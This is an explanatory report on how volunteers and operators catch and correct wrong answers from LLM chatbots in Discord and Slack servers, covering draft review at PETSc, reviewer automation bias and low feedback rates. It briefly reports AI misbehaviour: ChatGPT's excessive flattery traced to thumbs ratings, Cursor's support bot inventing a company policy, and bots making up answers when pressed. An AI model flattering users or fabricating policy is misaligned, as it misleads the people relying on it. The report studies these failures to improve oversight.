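# How volunteers supervise and correct AI chatbots in community chat servers

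## Chatbots in community servers and the people who supervise them

A community server is a shared chat space, such as a Discord server or a Slack workspace, that its own administrators and moderators run. Some of these servers now have a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The bot posts in channels much as a member does, and some of its answers to questions are wrong. The people who notice and correct these mistakes are mostly volunteers, either moderators or ordinary members who know the right answer. How well this works depends a good deal on who has permission to do what and on which part of the bot caused the mistake.

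### Channels, roles and permissions

Discord launched in 2015 as a voice and text application for people playing games together, and has since attracted hobbyists, teachers, software projects and professional teams. It has over 200 million monthly active users, according to its profile at Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety portal. Servers range in size from a few friends to large communities such as the official server of VRChat, a social virtual-reality platform, which had 308,826 members in January 2025, according to *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026). Each server has channels for different purposes, such as announcements, general chat or help with one topic. In a forum channel, every question opens its own thread.

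Roles determine what a member can do there. *A Party That Never Stops* (2025) describes a role as a label that carries permissions, from sending messages to banning people, and that administrators assign by hand or automatically. Discord's *How to Set Up Your Server's Roles for Members, Mods & Admins* (2025) recommends letting ordinary members view channels, post, and use a bot's commands. It recommends that moderators also be able to delete other people's messages, temporarily silence members, kick or ban them, and read the audit log, a history of actions taken on the server. Adding a bot to a server requires the "Manage Server" permission, which Discord lists for administrators. The "Administrator" permission overrides every channel restriction. Discord urges the utmost caution in giving it to any user or bot, since a bot with this permission could delete all the text channels faster than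 anyone could react.

Roles are also ranked. On Discord, members can act only on those whose highest role is below their own, and bots have roles too. So a moderator who ranks below the bot can delete its messages but cannot kick it from the server.

Deleting a chatbot's wrong answer does not give a moderator access to the documents, instructions or model that produced it. For the more elaborate Discord bots, those settings are commonly on a separate website with a separate login.

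### What the bots do, who builds them and how common they are

Online communities had bots long before today's language models. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes bots that post information, warnings to people who break the rules, welcomes and other prompts to take part, advertisements, and small games. MEE6 greets people who join a Discord server, and Mudae runs a game of collecting anime characters. A language model lets a bot handle messages that nobody anticipated. In one of the paper's examples, a member advertises a paid study in the wrong channel, and the bot replies with the name of the right channel.

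Factual errors matter most when a chatbot answers support questions. The company Kapa sells a bot for this purpose. According to its documentation page *Discord Bot*, the bot replies when someone mentions it and, if an administrator enables the feature, automatically answers every new post in a forum channel. In *Discourse Chatbot*, the developer merefield offers a plugin for the forum software Discourse that can take on a character, search old posts, and escalate a private conversation to staff. On the same page, merefield warns of "convincing but incorrect output".

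Communities often adopt bots built by outsiders. Kuo and colleagues report that these bots fit poorly because they allow little customisation, and their developers lack knowledge of the community and typically leave once the bot is running. They cite a study of more than two thousand requests on a Reddit forum where people ask for bots, which found that outside developers often struggled to understand what the community wanted. In other communities, a few technical members write the bot, which unintentionally places them above other members. Bots written by members can also cause problems, as when Wikipedia volunteers wrote bots to undo vandalism and ended up discouraging new contributors. Whether outsiders or members build the bot, most people who read its answers cannot change it.

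It is harder to say how many communities have such a bot. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (Doan and Seering, 2025) cites a figure that nearly one-third of all Discord servers use third-party bots. That figure covers bots of every kind, including those that moderate or post welcome messages, so it doesn't show how many servers use language-model bots.

Reddit is a useful comparison because its users label bots by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, used those votes to identify 3,389 bots and sorted them into 18 types, including moderation, utility, entertainment and conversation. Conversational bots had a burst of posting around the turn of 2021, when hobbyists ran GPT-2, an early language model, in forums set up for the purpose. The number of active bots of all types began to fall in early 2022,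 while AutoModerator, Reddit's official bot for applying configurable moderation rules, came to produce about ten times as much activity as all the others combined. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long-lived, well-liked bots.

### How a question becomes a reply

A VRChat member who was programming a virtual world once asked the support bot how to get the name of the button that a player had just pressed. Zhang and colleagues quote the question. In a typical support bot, a message like that goes through these steps:

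1. The platform passes the message to the bot's program, which decides whether to respond. A mention of the bot's name or a new forum post is the usual trigger. In Kuo and colleagues' system a language model makes this decision as well, by comparing the message with a written description of when each task applies.
2. The program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question. This is retrieval. Typically the software has already cut the documents into short chunks and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meaning. It computes one for the question too and picks the chunks whose numbers lie closest.
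3. The program joins several texts into one: the instructions, the retrieved chunks, the question, and sometimes the last few messages. The instructions, also called the system prompt, are the standing text that tells the model how to behave in every conversation, for example to answer only about VRChat and to keep a friendly tone.
4. The model continues the combined text, and the continuation is the answer.
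5. The program posts the answer under the bot's name.

The research prototype in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026) works this way, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It returns the retrieved chunks with the answer so readers can compare the two.

The fourth step doesn't check whether the answer is true. Retrieval makes a correct answer more likely by giving the model a relevant passage, but the closest passage may be out of date or about something slightly different, and the model also draws on its training. The bot told the VRChat member to use an event that would have done exactly what was needed, but Udon, VRChat's scripting system, did not seem to support it. Retrieval may have missed a page, or the model may have filled a gap with general programming knowledge. Zhang and colleagues could not find out which model, design or sources the bot used, and an ordinary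 member is in no better position to do so.

Typing the correction into the channel doesn't change the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and hold its knowledge. If the program includes recent messages in the third step, the model will often apologise, give the right answer, and take the correction into account for the rest of that conversation. This looks like learning, but when another member asks the same question in a new thread, the program assembles a new text without the correction, and the old answer can come back. Some bots can't use the correction even within the same conversation, such as Botender, which in its first release handles one message at a time.

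A lasting correction has to go somewhere the bot checks every time, which in practice means the document store, the instructions or the bot's settings. The company that makes the model may train a later one on conversations like these, but communities can't plan around that. Corrections typed in a thread can be a partial exception if the bot searches past threads. Kapa's *Answer your community's questions* recommends indexing these threads as well as the documentation, so that old answers become searchable. The bot might then retrieve the correction, but it might also retrieve the original mistake.

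### Four parties

Four parties have a hand in supervising such a bot, and one person can be several of them at once.

| Party | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Asker | The answer, and its sources if the bot shows them | Can object, rephrase, or ask people instead |
| Bystander | Any answer in a channel open to them, sometimes months later | Can reply or react |
| Moderator | The same channels, usually some private staff channels, and the audit log | Can delete the answer or restrict members |
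| Operator | The bot's documents, instructions and settings, and often a log of its conversations | Can change any of these, and so every later answer |

The person asking the question sees every mistake but has trouble recognising one, because they don't already know the answer. The VRChat programmer was unusual in knowing enough about Udon to doubt the chatbot's answer, and even they qualified their doubt with "I think?".

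Bystanders are the natural people to correct a chatbot, since someone in a big server probably knows the right answer, but they have to be present. Zhang and colleagues compared VRChat's bot channel with the neighbouring channel where members help each other, using messages from August 2023 to June 2024. The bot channel held 2,905 opening questions and 25,356 replies, and the bot itself wrote 19,920 messages. In the members' channel, people replied to each other in many distinct groups, linked by a few very active members. In the bot channel, replies mostly ran between individual members and the bot. Each bot answer ended by asking for a reaction to rate its quality, but hardly anyone gave one, and no answer received more than two. Silence may just mean that people were satisfied, and this is a single server with a bot that has probably changed since. Still, giving the bot a separate channel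 seems to remove the people who would notice its mistakes, and private messages have no bystanders at all.

From November 16, 2026, web searches will more readily show conversations from servers listed in Discord's public directory, in channels that administrators choose, according to Discord's *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover*. A wrong answer in one of those channels could later reach readers who never joined the server and have no way to object to it.

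Moderators have power over messages and members, but this may improve the bot's accuracy less than people might assume. They may also get answers from a different model than other members do. An administrator using merefield's plugin can choose a different model for each of three trust levels. A trusted moderator who repeats a newcomer's question to check a complaint could therefore get a correct answer from a better model and conclude that nothing is wrong.

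The operator is whoever configures the bot: an administrator, a technical member, a company's support team, or some mixture of these. Operators can see a lot of what members write. *Bots can Snoop* (2024) cites an analysis of more than 15,000 Discord chatbots in which over 40% asked for permission to read message history and fewer than 5% offered a privacy policy. But an operator with access to the messages may not read them, or may not recognize a wrong answer about Udon.

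### Approval, correction and the chain between error and fix

People use "human-in-the-loop" for two different arrangements. In draft review, a person approves, revises or discards the bot's answer before the asker sees it. In after-the-fact correction, the bot posts without review and people intervene if they notice a problem. Zhang and colleagues extend the term to an asker who authorises the bot to repost an unanswered question in the human channel.

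When volunteers are too busy to check a chatbot's answers, draft review makes the asker wait, while after-the-fact correction leaves any errors in place, with nothing to distinguish them from correct answers. A community that says it has a human in the loop therefore tells people little unless it also says whether volunteers check answers before or after they are posted.

For a chatbot's error to be corrected after posting, someone has to see it, recognise it as an error and report it. The report has to reach a person with the authority to change the bot, and the change has to last. In the VRChat case, the asker recognised the problem and asked for another method in the human channel, which was a sensible way to get the world working. But the people who heard about the error there were other members, and no one in the exchange that Zhang and colleagues quote reported it to the operator.

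A chain like this can fail often even if each link usually holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five links (seeing, recognising, reporting, authority, lasting) holds four times out of five, independently of the rest. Then only about a third of errors get a lasting fix, since 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. Real links are not independent, because an absurd answer gets noticed, mocked and reported within minutes, while a plausible one can fail at recognition and never reach the later links. An average would therefore overstate how often the most harmful errors get fixed. The following sections first cover draft review, which tries to stop errors before the chain is needed, and then take each link in turn.

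## Reviewing an answer before it is posted

PETSc is a free software library, with over 6,000 functions, for solving large systems of equations on parallel computers. Users email questions to its developers, who often answer much the same question again because the earlier answer is somewhere in twenty years of mailing-list archives. In June 2025, Barry Smith and other PETSc developers described a Discord bot that drafts replies to these emails. A developer has to approve each reply before it reaches the person who asked.

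### From email to approved reply

The process has four steps:

1. A user's email appears as a post in a private Discord forum.
2. A developer who wants a draft types the command /reply.
3. The bot retrieves passages from PETSc's documents, generates an answer and posts it in the same private forum, with three buttons underneath.
4. The developer presses "send", "discard" or "revise".

"Send" releases the answer to the user under the name of the developer who approved it. "Discard" throws the draft away, and someone still has to answer the question. "Revise" lets the developer have a partly usable draft changed and then decide about the new version. If nobody presses a button, the user gets no generated answer.

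In the VRChat server, the person who asked the question had to judge the bot's answer. Here a PETSc developer judges it first, and is much more likely to know whether a function exists or an option does what the draft claims. The bot also drafts an answer only when a developer asks for one, so someone has at least opened the question beforehand. If it drafted an answer to every incoming message, drafts would pile up and developers would rush through them.

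Choosing "Revise" can leave the user's real problem unaddressed, because someone editing a draft works on what it already says. They may fix a wrong option name and keep the rest, even though the user had chosen an unsuitable method and the draft never mentioned it. A developer writing from scratch would have started from the user's problem.

### Why the approver's name matters

Putting the approving developer's name on a bot's answer gives users someone to go back to if it is wrong, which they lack when only the bot is named. That developer has read the answer and can explain or withdraw it. The developer also has a reason to read the draft properly, because they have a reputation to protect among people they will deal with for years. Other developers can see who approved each answer and ask them about it.

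The name makes an error more harmful when it does get through, though. A user who would double-check a chatbot has good reason to believe a PETSc developer. So the name should mean that the developer has checked the content, and nothing in the software can guarantee this. A message to the mailing list of OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project, shows what happens when it doesn't. In *Posting results from generative "AI" (LLM) queries*, a subscriber complains about enthusiastic answers that look like unchecked chatbot output passed off as the sender's own experience. Some of them concerned a different open-source project that happened to have the same name. Each had a real person's name on it, and apparently that person hadn't noticed. (An invented name is worse still, like the human first name that the code-editor company Cursor gave its support bot, which made up a company policy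 in 2025.)

### The route without review

PETSc's bot also answers direct messages, and those answers skip review. Other members can't see them, so they can't correct mistakes later. A community that adopts draft review needs to look at every way of reaching the bot, including direct messages, mentions in other channels and any website widget. If one of them is faster because nobody checks the answers, people in a hurry will probably prefer it.

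### What has happened to the bot since

When its developers described it, the bot was in private testing and had not sent users any generated answers. It is unclear whether it has since. The agenda for a February user session (PETSc, 2026) includes a talk on AI coding assistants and an open discussion of AI, but nothing on the bot.

Some of the team's effort has gone into tools that work without an approver. In January 2026, Smith (*PETSc related MCP servers/agents*, 2026) announced three servers that connect AI tools to PETSc resources through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to use outside data and programs. He hoped people would try them and see whether they "help (or hinder)". With these servers, a user's own assistant generates the answer on the user's machine or account, and no PETSc developer sees it unless the user complains. That may well be the right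 choice for a small team, given how much time reviewing takes, but it returns the job of recognising errors to the asker.

One participant in *CFP*, a thread on the developers' mailing list about a 2025 grant round, rejected the assumption that generated text speeds the project up if the goal is a healthy community with trustworthy software and documentation. On that view, a generated draft that an expert must check is a poor substitute for the expert's own explanation.

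### How good the drafts were

The developers tested the drafting part of the system on 37 questions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared the model alone, the model with retrieval, and the model with retrieval and reranking. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing which version had produced it.

Reranking reorders search results after an initial retrieval. Ordinary retrieval compares embeddings, which is fast but crude. A reranking model then processes the question together with each of the top results, so that the passages given to the language model are more likely to contain the answer.

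| Version, compared with GPT-4o alone | Answers improved | Answers worsened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 20 | 3 | 14 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 25 | 0 | 12 |

With reranking, 33 of the 37 answers received the top score. The three answers that got worse with plain retrieval are a warning that a merely similar passage can lead the model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. Reranking seems to have removed that problem here, though 37 questions is a small sample. If they were a random sample of what users ask, the share of drafts below the top score could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

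One of the developers' examples is KSPBurb, a made-up solver whose name looks real because the names of PETSc's linear solvers begin with KSP, as in KSPGMRES. A language model can describe what KSPBurb does in the same tone it would use for a real solver. Such a fluent but baseless statement is called a hallucination. Retrieval helps only indirectly, because a similarity search always returns the nearest passages, whether or not any of them is about KSPBurb. The model still has to infer from the lack of any mention of KSPBurb that there is no such solver.

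A PETSc developer would discard a description of KSPBurb in seconds, but other errors are harder to see. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave six programming problems to coding agents built on three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2). The agents wrote readable, well-structured code, but they had trouble getting correct results on the harder problems and following PETSc's conventions. Often a program compiled, ran and gave the right answer but handled errors with CHKERRQ, a command that PETSc deprecated in 2022 in favour of PetscCall. Someone who works on PETSc would notice the old command immediately, but a reviewer who only ran the program would approve it.

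In a volunteer community, the reviewer may be whichever moderator is online, and a moderator who is good at settling arguments may know no more about the software than the person asking. Neat formatting and a confident explanation won't help them tell whether an answer is right, since bad answers now have these too.

Software can do part of the review. In the same benchmark, a program scores zero unless it compiles, runs without crashing, handles memory safely and follows basic PETSc usage rules. Language models then judge the programs that pass on qualities such as readability and the choice of solver. A support bot could run similar tests on any code in a draft before showing it to a reviewer, who could then focus on whether the answer fits the question. However, most questions in a community server can't be settled by compiling or running code, and the benchmark's language model scores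 have yet to be compared with independent expert reviews.

### How often reviewers catch the errors

The 37-question test measured the quality of the drafts, but not whether developers would have noticed the bad ones. Both matter because the share of answers reaching users that are wrong is roughly the share of drafts that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong drafts that reviewers approve.

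The closest evidence on whether reviewers catch errors comes from medicine, where hospitals have begun using language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 practising primary care physicians each answered 18 messages with the help of AI drafts. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician dealt with the errors in all four.

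A PETSc developer looking at three buttons is in almost exactly this situation, and the reviewers in the study were qualified to write the replies themselves. Still, the number may not transfer directly, because the study was small, no real patient would suffer from a mistake, and physicians answer far more messages than they would like. Developers reviewing answers about software they wrote may do better, while a volunteer checking answers about someone else's game at the end of an evening may do worse.

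*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with access to a model's recommendations. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group saw only correct recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, and their course had covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Telling moderators to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough, although the experiment can't show how much the course helped because it had no untrained group.

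The design of the review task also seems to matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in a data-annotation task. Requiring participants to supply a correction when they flagged an error made them engage less and accept more wrong suggestions, probably because accepting a suggestion took no extra work. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

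The PETSc buttons make approving a draft somewhat easier than rejecting it, because "send" finishes the job while "discard" leaves the developer with an email to answer. One remedy is to make rejection as easy as approval, for example by letting a reviewer discard a draft and pass the question to a colleague with one click. Choosing reviewers who are a little suspicious of the bot would probably help too, though they may be the people least willing to volunteer.

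If the four PETSc drafts below the top score all contained a real error, and developers missed errors as often as the physicians did, about 11% of drafts and about 7% of approved answers would be wrong. Review would have removed a third of the errors. Neither assumption is safe, since a draft can lose a point for being incomplete and the developers know their library, but the example shows how a good number of wrong answers could be posted even if a human approves every answer.

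### When approval becomes routine

Better drafts make careful review harder to sustain. A developer who has approved thirty good drafts in a row has little reason to expect that the next one is bad, and may start reading only the first lines. Reviewers then catch a smaller share of the bot's errors, but the bot makes fewer of them, so improving the drafts may still reduce the number that get posted. A reviewer's record from the bot's first weeks, when mistakes were common and everyone was curious, does little to predict how well they will review a year later.

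Operators can check the bot's log for signs of routine approval, such as a reviewer who never revises or discards anything, or who approves long answers within a few seconds. These signs are ambiguous, because an expert reviewing a run of good drafts would produce the same pattern. A better test is to plant a few drafts that are known to be wrong, as the medical researchers did, and count how many the reviewers reject. These could range from an easy one, such as a confident description of KSPBurb, to a harder one, such as a correct-looking program with an outdated command. The operator would have to block planted drafts from being posted, and should tell reviewers in advance that such tests happen. Volunteers who discover the tests by accident may feel tricked, and knowing about them may keep reviewers more alert.

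### A check that came too late

A reviewer's correct decision may protect no one if the software doesn't carry it out. This happened in Discord's own moderation system between May and July 2026. The case involved images rather than chatbot answers, but the process was similar, with software flagging something and a person deciding.

Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. According to the company, quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, this matching can produce false positives, so a member of its Trust & Safety team always reviews flagged content "before any action is taken". The system is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but because of a bug, it banned the account.

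The images included chessboards, game textures and screenshots of video game inventories. Discord hasn't explained why grids caused trouble. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a common image-matching technique that shrinks an image to a small greyscale version, divides it into squares and records how bright each is compared with its neighbours. If Discord uses something similar, a picture made of light and dark squares might easily resemble another one. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that one user claimed the system had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and that they were then permanently suspended.

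Staff apparently made the right decision about these harmless pictures, but the users remained banned. According to Discord's statement, the bug also stopped the system from lifting the bans automatically, even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts", as GMX quotes the company. Discord counted around 8,200 banned accounts from May until the week before its statement, plus about 200 more over the following weekend. It said that it had restored all of them. Windows Central reports that a community note under Discord's post on X, a correction written by other users, disputed this.

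This explanation comes from Discord, and outsiders can't check what the reviewers saw or when. If it is accurate, human review failed twice, because the penalty took effect before anyone had looked at the case and the later decision to clear the user's account had no effect. The reviewers may have had no sign of either problem, since a reviewer's screen shows the decision but may not show whether the user can log in again. Discord conceded that it should have caught the problem sooner.

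A draft-review bot can fail in the same two ways: it can post an answer before a reviewer presses a button, or "discard" can remove the draft from the reviewers' forum but leave a copy in the public thread. The operator can easily test for both by leaving one draft untouched, discarding another, and checking the public thread from an ordinary member's account. Repeating the test after every update to the bot is worthwhile, since Discord's bug lasted about two months.

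## Noticing and reporting a wrong answer after it is posted

A bot that posts without review relies on its readers to catch mistakes. A reader who spots one can press a thumbs-down button, add an emoji reaction, reply with the right answer or write to a moderator. The operator may also find the mistake later in the bot's log. These routes differ in who learns of the mistake and how much they learn.

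### Thumbs and emoji reactions

A thumbs-down button usually sends a record to the operator. According to Adobe's *Feedbacks*, a help page for a chatbot dashboard, the record contains the question, the answer, the rating, the date and an optional comment. If only the operator can see the record, the next person to read the answer gets no warning.

Readers can also report a wrong answer publicly with an emoji reaction. *Designing an Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Astronomy Research* (2024) describes a Slack bot at the Space Telescope Science Institute that adds a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down to each of its own answers, so that readers only have to click one. The server records the clicks, and in a group channel everyone can see the totals, which each start at one because they include the bot's own reactions. Later readers can see that someone disliked the answer, but they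 can't tell why or whether that person knew the subject.

People press thumbs-down for many reasons besides falsehood. *ENCO* (2024) reports on assistants that companies run for their staff. Of the answers that users rated one star or less, 44% had a documentation problem, meaning the assistant had no suitable document to draw on. In most of these, the assistant began by saying that it had found no relevant information. So some of the low ratings probably went to honest answers, and an operator who tried to prevent such ratings by making the bot always answer would get more made-up answers.

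Ratings can also reward answers that people like but that are wrong, since whether someone liked an answer is only loosely related to whether it was true. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, recount that in 2025 OpenAI traced ChatGPT's excessive flattery partly to a training signal that drew on thumbs ratings.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much the missing detail matters. The researchers had a language model plant an error in each of a set of good answers. In one example, it deleted the condition from a database command, so the command would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of feedback.

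| Feedback the model received | Errors Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Errors Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

In this experiment, feedback that only marked an answer as wrong produced about a third of the improvement that the full correction did. It may help even less in a community server, because the experiment's feedback was written to match a real error, whereas a downvote may be mistaken.

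A bot can ask users what was wrong with an answer. Meta's research chatbot in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) showed a menu of reasons after each thumbs-down, but "nonsensical" and "incorrect" shared one entry, so the menu didn't separate false answers from gibberish. A text box allows more detail, but people often struggle to fill it in. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people, several of whom found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer. The researchers then built a chat interface with several aids, including a panel where the model asks follow-up questions about vague complaints. In a test with 20 people on writing tasks, participants gave better feedback with this interface than with ChatGPT. A support bot could similarly ask one short question after a downvote.

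### Replies and messages to moderators

Unlike a downvote, a public reply can show what is wrong, what the right answer is, and where the documentation confirms it. Everyone in the channel can read it, including people who find the thread months later, so it is probably the most useful response for other members.

The operator may never see a member's correction, because nothing connects it to the bot's record of the answer unless the operator reads the channel or the software detects corrections. CrawlChat's *Answer correction*, a help page for a commercial support bot, describes how a member can reply with the right answer and add a puzzle-piece emoji, which makes the software save the reply for future questions. Adding the emoji takes a second, but members have to know about this feature to use it.

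Writing to a moderator is better for a mistake that could hurt someone, such as the command that erases every account, because a moderator can delete the answer at once. The message contains only what the reporter thinks to include, ideally a link to the answer and a sentence about the problem. Only the moderators see it, so other readers continue to trust the answer until somebody acts. The moderator then has to pass the report on to the operator, which is easy to forget once the answer is gone from the channel. Copying the question and answer before deleting them helps the operator reproduce the mistake.

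### The operator's log

Of these routes, only the log can cover answers nobody complained about. It often holds whole conversations, including private ones that no bystander saw. But a busy bot produces more conversations than a volunteer can read, so operators filter them. Kapa, a support-bot company, recommends in *How to Use the "Improve This Answer" Feature* filtering for "downvoted or uncertain" conversations to find answers that may need correcting.

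Reviewing a list of answers that the software marked as uncertain or that readers downvoted is a sensible start, but it misses false answers that nobody downvoted and the software did not mark. The community most needs help with those. An operator can find some of them by also reading a random sample of unflagged answers, say twenty a week. The sample also gives a rough idea of how often the bot is wrong, which the filtered list can't do, however long it is.

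Another option is to look for signs of trouble in users' follow-up messages. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used a language model to judge the sentiment of follow-up messages from Google developers to a coding assistant called Cider Chat. The model detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of all messages, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. They caution that frustration reflects how a user perceives an answer, and that a user may be content with a subtly wrong one.

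Complaints in follow-up messages also need sorting. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has not found an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to separate personal preferences like this from problems that would affect anyone asking the same question. The model classified just under half of the complaints as problems that would affect anyone.

An operator who relies on a language model to check whether a complaint led to a better answer could discard good corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of complaints to improve a model helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that results like these partly reflect poor judging. They looked at cases where only the answer revised with feedback had fixed the planted error. When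 Gemini 3 Flash had done the revising, a strong model preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. The judging models tended to favour changes of style.

### What Slackbot can flag by itself

Software can catch some errors before a reader does. Slack's help page for Slackbot, the assistant built into its workspaces, describes an automatic check for links to nonexistent files or messages and references to nonexistent people or channels. The software replaces each one with the tag "Link not found", "User not found" or "Channel not found". Slack advises anyone who sees a tag to review the whole answer carefully. This makes sense because if the channel in an answer is made up, the policy supposedly announced there may be too.

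The check works because Slack has a complete list of its own channels and users. A community could run a similar check wherever it has such a list. PETSc's bot, for instance, could compare every function name in an answer with the library's manual, which would catch the made-up solver KSPBurb. But this kind of check can't catch a false statement about a real function, or a working link to a page that doesn't support the answer.

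Slack relies on its users to report other problems. They click thumbs-down, tick boxes for the kinds of problem, and choose whether to include the conversation. Slack receives their last message to Slackbot either way. The form works only if the workspace allows feedback submissions. Slack uses the reports to look for patterns and improve the product. Because the reports go to Slack, a member who wants the workspace's own staff to know about a wrong answer needs to tell them separately.

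Slack also warns that when Slackbot answers "I don't know", the common reaction of telling it to try again without new instructions is likely to make it invent an answer to satisfy the user. It is better to name a channel or person whose messages might contain the answer. In a community server, a moderator who sees a member pressing the bot like this can offer a source or answer the question themselves.

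Two other pieces of advice on the page are less reliable. Slack suggests asking the same question in a new chat to see whether the answers agree. This can expose an answer the model made up, but if the cause is an outdated document, the bot may retrieve it again and repeat the mistake. Slack also says that unfamiliar information is probably a hallucination, because Slackbot draws only on material the user can already access. But people in a large workspace have access to thousands of messages they have never read, and they usually ask the bot for information they don't already know.

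### How often people give feedback, and who does

Measured feedback rates are low. In the Google data, developers rated about 0.6% of messages and 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, or 0.16%, alongside more than 10,000 repeated requests and nearly 5,000 rephrased ones. Many of the people who repeated or rephrased a request must have been unhappy with the answer, but they tried to get a better one rather than leave a rating, which does almost nothing for the person who gives it.

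People can give feedback more often when they have come to judge the system. Users of *BlenderBot 3*, a public research demonstration, liked or disliked between 6% and 7% of its messages. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users voted on 2.5% of the comments a website generated on research papers. Written feedback is also uncommon. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong".

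These are mostly private conversations. A public channel could draw more feedback because more people see each answer, but hardly anyone rated the answers in VRChat's public bot channel.

The people who give feedback aren't typical users. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments. The 78 who had used none of the feedback features most often said they didn't know about them. Many respondents came from AI forums and a paid research panel, so the survey's percentages don't represent ChatGPT users in general. But the inexperienced users Sharma and colleagues interviewed also hadn't known they could give feedback, and Frik and colleagues found that hard-to-find feedback tools and unclear wording were common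 across 32 AI products.

Reports probably overrepresent strong reactions too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that people may be more inclined to rate conversations that were notably helpful or problematic. In a community server, most reports could therefore come from experienced members complaining about spectacular failures, while newcomers who received a mildly wrong answer say nothing.

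### The chance that anyone reports an error

A simple model can show how these rates add up. Suppose that v people read a wrong answer, a share c of readers can recognise the error, and a share r of those who recognise it report it. Each reader then reports it with probability cr and fails to report it with probability 1 − cr. If readers act independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − cr)^v, so the chance of at least one report is

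1 − (1 − cr)^v.

In an example with invented numbers, a bot posts 400 answers a week, and 8% of them, or 32, are wrong. Ten people read each answer. One reader in ten can recognise an error, and one in five of those readers reports it, so each reader has a 2% chance of reporting a given error. The chance that at least one of the ten reports it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Readers therefore report about 6 of the 32 errors, and the other 26 stay up unreported.

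Doubling the share of readers who report errors, perhaps by making the button easier to find, raises the chance of a report to about 34%, or 11 reported errors a week. Moving the bot from a quiet channel to one where 50 people read each answer raises the chance to about 64%, or 20 errors a week. In a private message, only the asker reads the answer, so the chance falls to 2% at best, or less than one error a week.

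The Google figures are a rough check on the invented figure of 2% per reader. If 8% of Cider Chat's answers were wrong and every rating was a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, users would have flagged 7.5% of the errors. The true share must be lower because some ratings were positive, so 2% is not absurdly pessimistic.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. Bystanders may each wait for someone else to act, as in John Darley and Bibb Latané's experiment on emergencies (1968). According to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), 62% of participants in that experiment helped a victim when there was one other bystander, but only 31% did when there were four others. If every bystander had acted at those rates, the chance that somebody helped would have been about 86% with two bystanders and 84% with five, so the additional people would have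 made no real difference.

The same could happen in a chat server. If the number of readers doubles to 20 and each is half as likely to report what they recognise, the chance of a report stays at 18%. The strength of this effect online is uncertain, and Obermaier et al. (2014) noted that researchers had not settled whether it occurs there at all. A wrong answer about a game is also not an emergency. Still, people in a channel can't see whether others are ignoring an answer, checking it or asleep, so they can easily assume that someone else will deal with it. Once a member has replied with the right answer, others have little reason to press thumbs-down, so the operator's log may contain no complaint about an error that the whole channel knows about.

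Readers also tend to miss the same errors, for instance when confident wording hides them, and a larger audience doesn't help if nobody in it recognises the error. Suppose one in five readers can recognise half of the errors and nobody can recognise the other half. The average chance of a reader recognising an error is still one in ten, but 100 readers would report only about 49% of the errors, compared with the 87% that the formula predicts from the average.

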